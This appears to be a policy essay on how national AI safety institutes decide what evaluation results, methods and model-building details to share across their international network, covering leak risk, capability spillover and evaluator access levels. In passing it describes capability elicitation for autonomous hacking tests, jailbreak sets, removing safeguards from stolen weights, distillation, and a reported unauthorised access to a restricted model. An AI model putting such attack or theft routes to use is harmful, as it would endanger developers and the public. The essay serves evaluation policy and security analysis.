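# What National AI Safety Institutes Share and Withhold: Competition, Security and Model-Building Details

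## What AI safety institutes learn and why they share it

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and other governments soon followed. The institutes often examine a model before its developer releases it, so they learn things that rival companies, rival governments and criminals would like to know. In November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Union formed an international network and agreed to share what they learn "as appropriate". The phrase has no agreed definition. In practice, institutes weigh company secrets, national advantage and the harm a leaked document could do against the value of letting other countries see the same evidence.

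### The institutes and how they get models

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) surveys the seven jurisdictions that had an AI safety institute or similar body at the time: the UK, the US, Japan, the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes as a "first wave". All three are technical government bodies that work only on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers. Their main work is evaluation, which means running structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. They pay particular attention to abilities that could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a chemical or biological weapon. The EU's AI Office does similar testing but also has regulatory authority over the whole European AI market.

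The design for AI safety institutes came from Britain. In April 2023 the UK government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.) By November, when Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute. It took its present name, the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. BABL AI's *International AI Safety Coalition Renames Itself to Emphasize AI Evaluation Science* linked that change to a sharper focus on national security.

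The American body has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a more commercial emphasis, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "super intelligence". Within two weeks the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026),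 an Associated Press story from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Neither institute has legal power of its own to demand a model, so both rely on developers' consent. They most want pre-deployment access, the chance to test a model before its release. In Britain this began with promises that company heads, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, made in 2023, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. The US institute works through signed agreements. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft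 and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, because testers learn little about whether a model could carry out a dangerous request if it refuses. An executive order of June 2026 set up a government review of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release, but this too is voluntary, according to Newsday.

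Most other institutes have access to far less information than those in the UK and US. Thurnherr's *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), a policy paper written at King's College London, gives two reasons. First, an institute in the same jurisdiction as a frontier developer has more direct access to what that developer knows. Second, institutes produce much of the useful knowledge themselves when they design tests and work out how to interpret them, and the British institute has had more staff and experience for that than most. An institute in Nairobi or Canberra can buy access to a model on release day like any other customer, but for earlier access or a version without safeguards, it will usually depend on what the UK or US shares. Even the UK institute's access is less secure than it looks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)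 relayed a report that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the UK institute models before release, and dropped the request only in October 2026.

### What one evaluation produces

An institute that tests a model ends up with more than the test results. In an invented example, a developer gives an institute access to an unreleased model three weeks before launch, and the institute wants to know whether the model could break into a company's computer network without human help. The team builds a simulated network and writes 40 tasks, from guessing a weak password to taking over the main server. When it finishes, it has six kinds of information, listed here roughly from most to least sensitive.

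- Facts about the model. The developer has explained how large the model is, something of how it was trained, and which safeguards are missing from the test version. The gravest secrets of this kind are the architecture, which is the design of the model's network, and the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. The team in this example works over a secure connection and never receives them.
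- The method for drawing out the model's abilities, which specialists call capability elicitation. On the first day the model completes 4 of the 40 tasks. After two weeks of trying better instructions, adding hacking tools and allowing more computing time, the team gets it to complete 19. The recipe behind that improvement could work just as well for an attacker.
- The test questions. If the 40 tasks and their solutions leak, they may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores on the test will then mean little. The Canadian institute advises evaluators to keep sensitive cyber and weapons-related datasets private for this reason, and to prevent misuse, according to a summary in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) (AISI is the UK institute's abbreviation).
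- The raw transcripts, a record of everything the model wrote and did. Where the model succeeded, the transcript amounts to a set of working instructions.
- The scores. Nineteen tasks out of 40, against 11 for the developer's previous model, gives away nothing about how to build or misuse the system. Before launch, though, a competitor would be glad to have the figure.
- Lessons about testing. The team found that its original time limit cut the model off in the middle of long tasks and made it look weaker than it was. Any other tester could use that lesson, and it exposes almost nothing about the model.

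The order is only approximate. A transcript of a successful break-in may be more dangerous than a developer's remark about model size, and releasing a full transcript also tends to reveal the test questions and elicitation prompts. A score loses much of its commercial value once the model is on sale. The facts about the model come from the company, while the institute produces the rest itself and can share it more freely, subject to whatever it promised the developer. Thurnherr sorts these kinds of information into three tiers, from what the UK and US should share by default to what they should keep from the wider group.

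### The Network and the words "as appropriate"

That wider group grew out of a statement of intent that governments signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Its members met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with the US as first chair. The ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the UK institute listed the same ten in July 2026. In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK took over as coordinator, as announced in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The British and American institutes have also dropped "safety" from their names.

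China is not a member. Several Chinese organisations have formed a Chinese AI Safety Network, but Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in it and little published information about what it does. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a separate body based in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026). Its purpose is much broader than testing models.

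The founding text, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024), takes up little more than a page. It sets out four areas of work, and each carries the same kind of qualification:

| Area | What members plan to do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and share the most relevant results | "as appropriate" |
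| Testing | Build common best practices, which "may include" joint tests and sharing the results of domestic evaluations | "as appropriate" |
| Guidance | Develop shared approaches, for example to interpreting tests | "where appropriate" |
| Inclusion | Share information and technical tools with countries at all levels of development | "where appropriate" |

The text sets no test for what is appropriate and assigns nobody to decide, so the decision falls to whichever member holds the information. Members only "plan" to share research results, and the wording on evaluation results is even weaker, since joint work "may include" sharing them. A member could therefore withhold all its evaluation scores without breaching the agreement.

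Before the San Francisco meeting, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) that the Seoul statement had specified no goals or mechanisms for collaboration. Another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), used its *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to urge members to identify which kinds of information they should exchange. The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, but that document covers how to run an evaluation.

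### The case for sharing

Advocates of sharing claim three main benefits for it: agreement on methods and standards, trust between countries, and less duplicated work.

Agreement on how to measure AI models matters because results are not yet comparable. CSIS argued that requiring a developer to prove a model safe by a different metric in each of ten jurisdictions is inefficient and often prohibitively expensive. With shared definitions, regulators could use the same metrics and each government could still set its own threshold. Thurnherr adds that a common view of reasonable standards makes developers less likely to move to wherever the rules are weakest. Experts from the US, UK and Singaporean institutes led the Network's first joint test, which examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, one type of factual error and performance in several languages. According to NIST's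 *FACT SHEET* on the launch, the exercise raised the problem that small differences in method can affect the results. Two institutes could therefore publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake, and they would need to share their methods to find out why.

Institutes may agree too soon. Thurnherr warns of lock-in, where a strategy or research agenda becomes harder to correct once an institute has shared it with several others. Evaluation is a young science, and today's best practice may look poor in two years. Ten governments will revise a common standard more slowly than one institute revises its own.

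Sharing can also build trust. As models become more capable, other countries may come to hold the UK and US responsible for dangers that only those two can examine. Thurnherr proposes openness as a "confidence building measure". By sharing their findings with partners, their institutes signal that they take this responsibility seriously and gain credibility that they can use if a crisis later calls for closer cooperation.

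This works only if the partners believe they are seeing something close to the full picture, yet the institute that shares also chooses what to show. An institute that passes on nothing but its lessons about testing shows that it will share information it loses nothing by giving away. Disclosures that would impress a partner more, such as an early warning about an unreleased model, are much more sensitive, so the reasons to withhold them are stronger. Other members can also reasonably wonder how the US institute's stated duties affect what Washington sends them. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments among those duties, and in February 2026 NIST (2026) wrote that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests in the Network's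 discussions.

Less duplication is the most practical of the three benefits. Institutes are small, and people who can test frontier models are scarce. In the invented example, a second institute that received the 40 tasks and the warning about the time limit could save weeks. CSIS described this as an economy of scale. *Safer together*, an essay drawing on work by the non-profit The Future Society, suggests that institutes could also specialise and recognise one another's evaluations, so that a model tested in one country would not need the same test in nine more. Collaboration takes staff time, which would offset some of the saving, but the smallest members could still gain a lot.

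Some duplication is worthwhile, however. A second team that reuses the first team's tasks and settings also repeats its errors. If the first team had never noticed its faulty time limit, every institute relying on its work would have underrated the model in the same way. Thurnherr calls this danger a research "monoculture" and wants several institutes to scrutinise some results and methods independently. The Llama exercise supports that view, since a score that shifts with small changes of method needs checking by people who did not choose the method. Dependence is also politically risky. The essay from The Future Society's work warns that diplomatic tension could lead a partner to stop cooperating, with serious consequences for anyone who had relied on it to cover a critical area of safety. When the US institute stopped publishing its assessments in 2026, any government that had relied on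 them had to find another source or do the testing itself.

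## How to judge whether a piece of information is safe to share

### Thurnherr's framework

The Network's founding text does not explain how an official should decide whether "as appropriate" covers a sensitive document. In March 2025, Thurnherr proposed a test for the British and American institutes, because they had the most to share. The test consists of three questions about any piece of information.

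1. Would sharing it bring a benefit, such as agreement on methods, more trust or less duplicated work?
2. Does it include anything proprietary or otherwise sensitive?
3. If it leaked, could it advance research into AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

If sharing brings no benefit, there is no reason to take any risk. Otherwise the official answers each of the two risk questions with "no", "unclear" or "yes". If both answers are "no", the institute should share the information with the whole Network by default. If either is "yes", it should withhold the information from the Network for now, though it might still share it bilaterally with a trusted ally. For the remaining combinations, the institute decides case by case according to its own country's priorities. The rule is cautious, since only one of the nine possible pairs of answers leads to sharing by default, while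 three lead to a case-by-case decision and five to withholding.

Thurnherr sorted 14 kinds of information this way:

| Kind of information | Tier | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| How to set up and run an institute, including its research plans | Share by default ("No Brainers") | Helps newer institutes and prevents needless duplication |
| Evaluation standards: which models to test, and how | Share by default | Helps members run and interpret tests |
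| Risk management standards: how to estimate a risk | Share by default | Gives members common evidence, while each government sets its own limits |
| Software for running evaluations | Share by default | Lets other institutes contribute sooner |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Share by default | Would make an international reporting system easier to build |
| Unpolished safety and evaluation research | Case by case ("Gray Area") | Saves work, but may contain capability research |
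| Risk estimates and forecasts of future abilities | Case by case | Could show a malicious actor which model is worth breaking into |
| Detailed evaluation methods, including elicitation | Case by case | Would let more institutes test, but could also help an attacker |
| Results of pre-release tests, once the model is out | Case by case | Depends on the level of detail; the developer may object |
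| Results of tests on models already released | Case by case | Same as above |
| Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Withhold ("High Trust") | Could expose weaknesses and help someone steal a model |
| Results of pre-release tests, before the model is out | Withhold | Could reach competitors and damage relations with the developer |
| Access to an unreleased model | Withhold | Same as above |
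| Proprietary model information: weights, datasets, algorithms, development know-how | Withhold | Same as above |

Timing matters as much as content. The score of 19 out of 40 in the invented hacking test belongs in the bottom tier three weeks before launch and in the middle tier the day after. The level of detail also matters, and Thurnherr allows that a vaguer report of a cyber incident could go to the whole Network. The lesson about the time limit gets two "no" answers, so it can go to everyone at once.

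IAPS also supported bilateral sharing, suggesting that methods for national security tests stay among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence and have the facilities to protect it. These tests often involve classified information, which a new institute may be unable to store.

### Rivals, malicious users and suppliers

The two risk questions cover three harms that call for different precautions: a leak to a rival, a leak to a malicious user, and a loss of trust by the company that supplied the information.

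A rival is a company or government that builds its own models. It already has engineers and chips, so it gains most from information that shortens its work, such as a training method. Even a test result may be useful. Thurnherr points out that leaked results could lead competitors to research directions they had not considered promising.

A malicious user usually can't train a frontier model and wants to misuse an existing one. A criminal gang would therefore gain almost nothing from a description of the model's architecture, but a great deal from a set of prompts that defeats its safeguards. A rival laboratory would generally gain much from the description and little from the prompts. Weights are dangerous in either group's hands, since a rival can study them and a criminal can run them.

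An institute can lose a developer's trust even if nothing leaks. If a developer explains its training process to the UK institute, which passes the explanation to nine partners, the developer may say less next time even if all nine keep it secret. Araujo and colleagues noted that companies might not want sensitive model data to move freely across several jurisdictions. Some developers have put conditions in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company that aims to tell governments about a model posing a serious public danger, but makes details of the model and its test results "subject to adequate confidentiality and security measures". An institute without legal powers can do little if a developer stops talking. It may not even know what to ask for, as Thurnherr observes.

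Considering each harm separately makes some decisions easier. A developer's permission largely removes the problem of trust, but it doesn't make a leaked attack method less dangerous. An institute may also have to withhold a harmless fact because it promised not to repeat it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which Thurnherr co-authored, makes a finer distinction between work that advances AI capabilities everywhere and work that helps a rival catch up with the leader. A government might share a finding that speeds up all developers equally but withhold one that helps a rival catch up. The paper also describes the danger that a partner could plant a hidden weakness in jointly developed software, which Thurnherr's questions miss because they cover only what an institute sends out. An institute therefore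 needs to check any testing software it receives, even though Thurnherr rates such software safe to send out.

### When safety research also improves capabilities

To answer the question about leaks, an official must be able to recognise capability research. This is often difficult because of capability spillover, the part of a safety finding that also helps make AI systems more capable.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls these side effects "capabilities externalities". In the paper's example, a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure either by improving the measured property alone or by building a model that is better at everything, including the safety test. The better all-round model may also be more dangerous in the wrong hands.

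Their examples include training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. This can make the model follow users' wishes more closely, but people also prefer clever answers, so the same training can make it more capable. Similarly, a model can become more truthful by knowing more facts, by judging better how sure it should be, or by no longer asserting things it represents as false. Knowing more facts makes the model more capable, while the other two are closer to pure safety improvements.

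In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to replace such arguments with measurements. They gave each of several dozen language models a general capability score, which was a weighted combination of its results on 12 ordinary benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics and medical knowledge. They chose the weights that best separated the models from one another. They then checked whether models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on various safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean identical rankings, and one near zero would mean no relationship.

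Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation that developers used as a measure of alignment with human preferences, had a 79% correlation with capability. For resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards, the correlation was between −28% and −43% on three sets of attacks, so the more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to break. Results also differed between two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure had a correlation of 95.5% with the models' accuracy and the other only 20.1%, because the first also rewards a model for being right. Ren and colleagues concluded that intuition is a poor guide to which safety benchmarks track capability.

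Later work shows that small samples can mislead. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined a benchmark in which models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. A score that counted success on both safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with general knowledge, while a score that counted only the safe records had a correlation of 0.16. Across the first nine models tested, the correlation for safe records had been 0.85, which would have led to the opposite conclusion.

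None of this measures spillover directly. These studies compare scores across models, whereas an institute needs to know how much a particular finding would help someone who obtained it. A benchmark made up of working jailbreaks, for example, contains dangerous material even if its scores are unrelated to general capability. Direct estimates of spillover are hard to find. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how to divide computing power between safety and other uses, includes cases with spillover but assumes its strength is 0.2. An official with a new safety technique will therefore often have to answer "unclear", which is one reason Thurnherr places early safety research in the middle tier.

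Some safety knowledge can be separated from sensitive information, though. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. They think the nearest equivalents in AI may be shared protocols and research into verification, meaning ways to check claims about AI systems and their use.

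### How leak risk grows with the number of recipients

Thurnherr observes that sharing with more parties makes a leak more likely. A simple calculation with illustrative percentages shows by how much.

Suppose each recipient of a document has a probability p of leaking it, and one recipient's leak has no bearing on another's. The chance that a given recipient keeps the secret is 1 − p. The chance that all n recipients keep it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is:

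1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the document, sending it to all nine other members of the Network creates a 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 16.6%, chance of at least one leak. This is a little less than nine times 2%, because the simple sum would count cases with two or more leaks more than once.

Institutes differ in how well they protect documents. Suppose eight of the nine each have a 1% chance of leaking and the ninth has a 10% chance. The average is still 2%, and the chance of at least one leak is 17.0%, about the same as before. But leaving out the weakest member cuts that chance to 7.7%, whereas leaving out one of nine equally secure members only reduced it from 16.6% to 14.9%. Identifying the member with poor security may therefore be more useful than debating the group's size. IAPS proposed a tiered Network along these lines, in which only core members, with strong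 cybersecurity, would have access to everything.

Leaks may also share a cause. If several institutes store files with the same supplier, one intrusion could expose them all. Suppose each of the nine still has a 2% chance of leaking, but half of that risk comes from a supplier they all use. The chance of at least one leak falls to about 9.6%, because many leaks that would have happened separately now happen together. This is an improvement if they all hold the same document, since one stolen copy does about as much damage as nine. It is worse if each institute holds different secrets, because the chance of losing all of them at once is now 1%, when it would be practically zero with independent leaks. And if the common supplier adds to each member's existing 2% risk, the overall risk goes up.

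One leak can also make another more likely, which the formula above does not account for. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that a group had gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, partly because one member worked for a contractor. The group had reportedly guessed where to find the model using information from an earlier breach at Mercor, an AI training startup. An institute that learns of a breach at one partner should raise its estimate of the risk at the others, particularly if the stolen material describes how those partners work.

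The same arithmetic helps to decide whether to add one more recipient. If eight members already have the document, a ninth increases the chance of at least one leak by 0.02 × 0.98⁸, or 1.7 percentage points. If a leak would do 100 units of harm, on whatever scale the institute uses, the ninth member is worth including if that brings more than 1.7 units of benefit. It might easily do so if the member's staff would repeat the test and catch a mistake, but probably not if they would only file the document. For a recipe that could do 10,000 units of harm, the threshold is 170 units. For the lesson about the time limit, the harm is close to zero, so the institute can send it to everyone.

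The ninth recipient adds less than the full two points because the calculation counts no extra harm from a second leak. That is fair if the first leaker posts the document online, but it understates the harm if the first copy goes quietly to a foreign intelligence service and the second to a criminal group.

An institute can also reduce the risk without excluding a member. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide risk into the severity of the hazard, exposure to it and vulnerability to it. In their example, a company worried about leaks through its suppliers can choose more trustworthy ones, restrict their access, or encrypt the data. An institute could similarly remove the dangerous passages from a report, or let partners read it on a secure system without keeping a copy. None of these measures repairs the institute's relations with a developer that never agreed to the sharing, and the leak formula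 omits that harm.

### Limits of the framework and what has changed

Thurnherr's ratings are one author's judgments, not based on leak records or on measurements of how much a given disclosure would help anyone, and the paper calls the results preliminary. Another careful reader could answer "unclear" where Thurnherr answered "no", and a single changed answer moves an item to a different tier.

The Canadian institute has since taken a different approach. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published in July 2026 by ISED, the government department that houses the institute, starts with the audience. It distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as governments and designated evaluation networks, and the developers themselves. Evaluators could securely send findings about jailbreak methods to members of the Network but withhold them from the public. Thurnherr would decide whether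 to share such methods case by case. The two positions are compatible, since the Canadian advice also calls for careful analysis before anyone sends such material, but their defaults differ. Under the Canadian advice, evaluators should maximise transparency and then justify exceptions.

A weakness of the rule is that the size of the benefit hardly counts. Once sharing has some benefit, a single "yes" on risk keeps the information from the Network, however much the partners would gain. Suppose an institute finds, before launch, that a model can break into hospital networks unaided. The result belongs in the bottom tier, even though other governments could best use the warning in the weeks before launch. The institute could still warn close allies bilaterally, but that does little for the other members. The calculation in the previous section handles this case better because it compares the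 expected harm of each extra recipient with the benefit.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the categories are also broad. "Evaluation results" covers both a model's score in Swahili comprehension and its ability to help make a pathogen. Splitting such categories would replace many "unclear" ratings with firmer answers. The test also omits three drawbacks of sharing: the staff time it takes, research monoculture, and the difficulty of changing a strategy once others have adopted it. Thurnherr suggests that future versions could add these, and could count compatibility between countries' methods as a benefit.

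Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent revision because it depends on conditions that might not last, such as the UK and US institutes knowing more than the others. In September 2026, Ruberry reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the UK institute (*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026), and Kelly relayed reports that new OpenAI models would be off limits too (*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, 2026). Although Washington dropped its objection the following month, the UK's advantage in early access now looks fragile. Its advantage in expertise is more secure. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and it can keep producing test methods and software even when it has no unreleased model to examine.

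American participation has also weakened. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) traced each member's role in the Network's three published joint tests, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The United States took no part in the third, and the search found no later exercise. In April, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) described the Network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal". That overstates the decline, since the members completed their joint guidance on evaluation three months later and the United States was still among the ten. But a framework for what the American institute shares by default has less effect if the institute does less of the Network's joint work.

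Thurnherr wrote that company trust would matter less if the institutes gained more power to compel disclosure. Neither institute has gained such a power of its own, so losing a developer's cooperation is as serious as it was in 2025. It may be more serious for the UK institute, now that it has seen how quickly access can disappear.

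## Architectures, weights and training methods

Leaks of weights, training methods and architecture would help different people by very different amounts, but Thurnherr puts all proprietary model information under one heading. Evaluators also receive much less of this material than readers might assume from that heading.

### What each detail would give a recipient

A leak of weights would do the most harm. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, but anyone who copies the resulting file can run the model without doing any research. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) explains that the recipient can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. The developer can also no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The main obstacle to running a stolen model is its size. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer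 Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single AI chip can hold. A thief would have to own or rent several servers to run a model of that size, which an organised gang could do.

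Training methods let a recipient build a similar model more cheaply, but only if the recipient can build models at all. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of training on human feedback. A rival that had stolen the technique before its publication would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. The study therefore rates some methods as more valuable strategically than any single model. A thief without chips, data and skilled engineers could do little with such a method except sell it.

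Techniques that developers apply after the main training run can be cheap enough for a small team to try on a model it has downloaded. Leaking such a technique would help many more people than leaking a recipe for training a frontier model from scratch. Training data belongs at about the same level as training methods, since a recipient needs a large computing cluster to benefit from most of it.

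Disclosing a model's architecture usually does the least harm because it only narrows a rival's search. A developer chooses the number of layers, their width and how they connect by testing candidates in trial runs, and knowing the market leader's choices would save some of those runs. The saving could be large. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million. That figure covers all of the company's work, so it doesn't measure the cost of the search, but it suggests that the final run is a small part of total spending. Even so, a rival that knows the architecture still lacks the data and the training recipe, and outsiders can sometimes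 work out part of the design from a model's answers and speed.

This order reflects how many people could misuse a leak and how soon. The order would be different for a government with its own large computing clusters, which might prefer a training method it can use for years to a model that will soon be out of date. An exceptional architecture can also be worth more than any one set of weights. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is a compact idea, and participants in the RAND study's workshop thought that something like it could leak through an overheard phone call. The details also overlap, because a weights file largely reveals the architecture and can reveal some of the training methods.

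### What evaluators receive

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three levels, each combining a way of using the model with an amount of background information.

- AL1, or black-box access: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The developer adds basic facts, such as which topics it left out of the training data.
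- AL2, or grey-box access: the evaluator also sees some internal values, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and can train the model further on chosen examples. The developer explains more, including how its safety filters work.
- AL3, or white-box access: the evaluator can inspect and alter the model's internal calculations in full. The developer also describes in detail how it assembled the training data and shares its own test reports.

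Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, for days rather than weeks. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. Background information can be just as limited. OpenAI once assured METR, another private evaluator, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

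An institute can have privileged access to a model and still learn almost nothing about its inner workings. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American institutes, compares Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards were switched off. Access to a model without safeguards still counts as black-box access in the scheme above, because the evaluator sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

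The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has used the same three levels to assess which kinds of access are dangerous. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with funding from Google. They rated each kind of access against a list of security risks. "High" means the access is a primary route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means the access makes the harm easier, and "low" means it contributes only indirectly. Three of the risks directly concern model-building details: theft of a working copy, reconstruction (learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one) and accidental exposure.

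| What the evaluator can reach | Access levels | Theft of the model | Reconstruction | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | AL1–AL2 | Medium | Low | Low |
| Internals, to read | AL2–AL3 | High | Medium | High |
| Internals, to change | AL2–AL3 | Medium | – | Medium |
| Settings, such as standing instructions | AL1–AL2 | – | – | Medium |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | – | High | High |
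| Evaluation data and results | AL1–AL2 | – | Medium | High |
| Connected tools and software | AL1–AL2 | – | – | – |
| Computing infrastructure | AL2–AL3 | Medium | Low | Medium |

Only read access to a model's internals has a high risk rating for theft, and only access to training data has a high rating for reconstruction. Both start at AL2, so an evaluator with black-box access sees almost no model-building details. Access to prompts and answers still has a medium rating for theft because it allows distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers in bulk and trains a copy on them. Any customer can attempt this once the model is on sale, so an institute's access adds little to the risk.

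Model-building details can start to leak at AL2 even if the developer discloses none. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal facts about its size and design. An institute that shared a full record of those probabilities with its partners might therefore unintentionally reveal part of the architecture.

The two papers differ on what the top level includes. Hurel and colleagues define AL3 as full access to the weights, architecture and training data. In the original scheme, an evaluator can do white-box work through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the list of background information to disclose doesn't mention the model's architecture. An institute working through such an interface could study how the model represents a lie, for example, but it would have no weights to share. It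 would mainly have documents to protect, especially those on how the developer chose its data.

The RUSI ratings are expert judgments, which the paper calls indicative. They cover private evaluators and independent researchers testing closed models, whose weights are not released, so they apply to government institutes only by analogy. They rate the danger of giving someone access, not the danger of that person passing on what they learned.

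### The argument for withholding the details

The case for keeping model-building details from the Network has four premises:

1. The institute holds such details.
2. Its partners can do their work without them.
3. Sharing them more widely makes a leak likelier.
4. A leak would help a rival.

If all four are true, sharing creates a risk and brings little benefit, so the institute should withhold the details.

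For many evaluations, the institute doesn't have these details. A team with black-box access has no weights or training recipe to share, so it gives up nothing by agreeing to withhold them. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, there is little left to keep secret. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights along with a technical report, and the British and American institutes jointly published their findings on it. An institute is more likely to hold fragments, such as a list of excluded training topics or something an engineer mentioned on a call. These can still matter, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another.

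Partners can do most of their work without model-building details. In the invented hacking test described earlier, a second institute would need the 40 tasks and access to the model, but not its architecture. Some safety research, however, requires access to a model's internals. Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, and white-box methods have uncovered dangerous abilities and misaligned behaviour that black-box testing missed. AISI says some of its Model Transparency team's work requires access to weights.

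This need is a weaker argument for sharing secrets than it first appears. A partner institute can develop its methods on open-weight models. To look inside a closed model, it needs access from the developer, and a description of the architecture from the British or American institute would be a poor substitute. Sharing a few summary facts is easier to justify. For example, a model may do badly on questions about viruses because the developer removed the subject from its training data, or because it is following an instruction to refuse questions it could answer. A partner that can't tell which is true may misread the score. Telling the partner that the developer excluded the topic would help it a lot and be of little use to a rival.

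Each additional recipient raises the risk of a leak, as the calculation in the previous section shows, but that doesn't mean a leak is likely. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. One case can't establish how often leaks happen, but it shows that vetting recipients isn't always enough.

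The risk of a leak also depends on how well each recipient protects what it receives. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, shaped most later work on the subject. According to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the study, it identified 38 distinct ways to steal weights and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced states. It also defined five security levels. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, one at level 3 can probably stop criminal syndicates and disloyal employees, and one at level 5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states.

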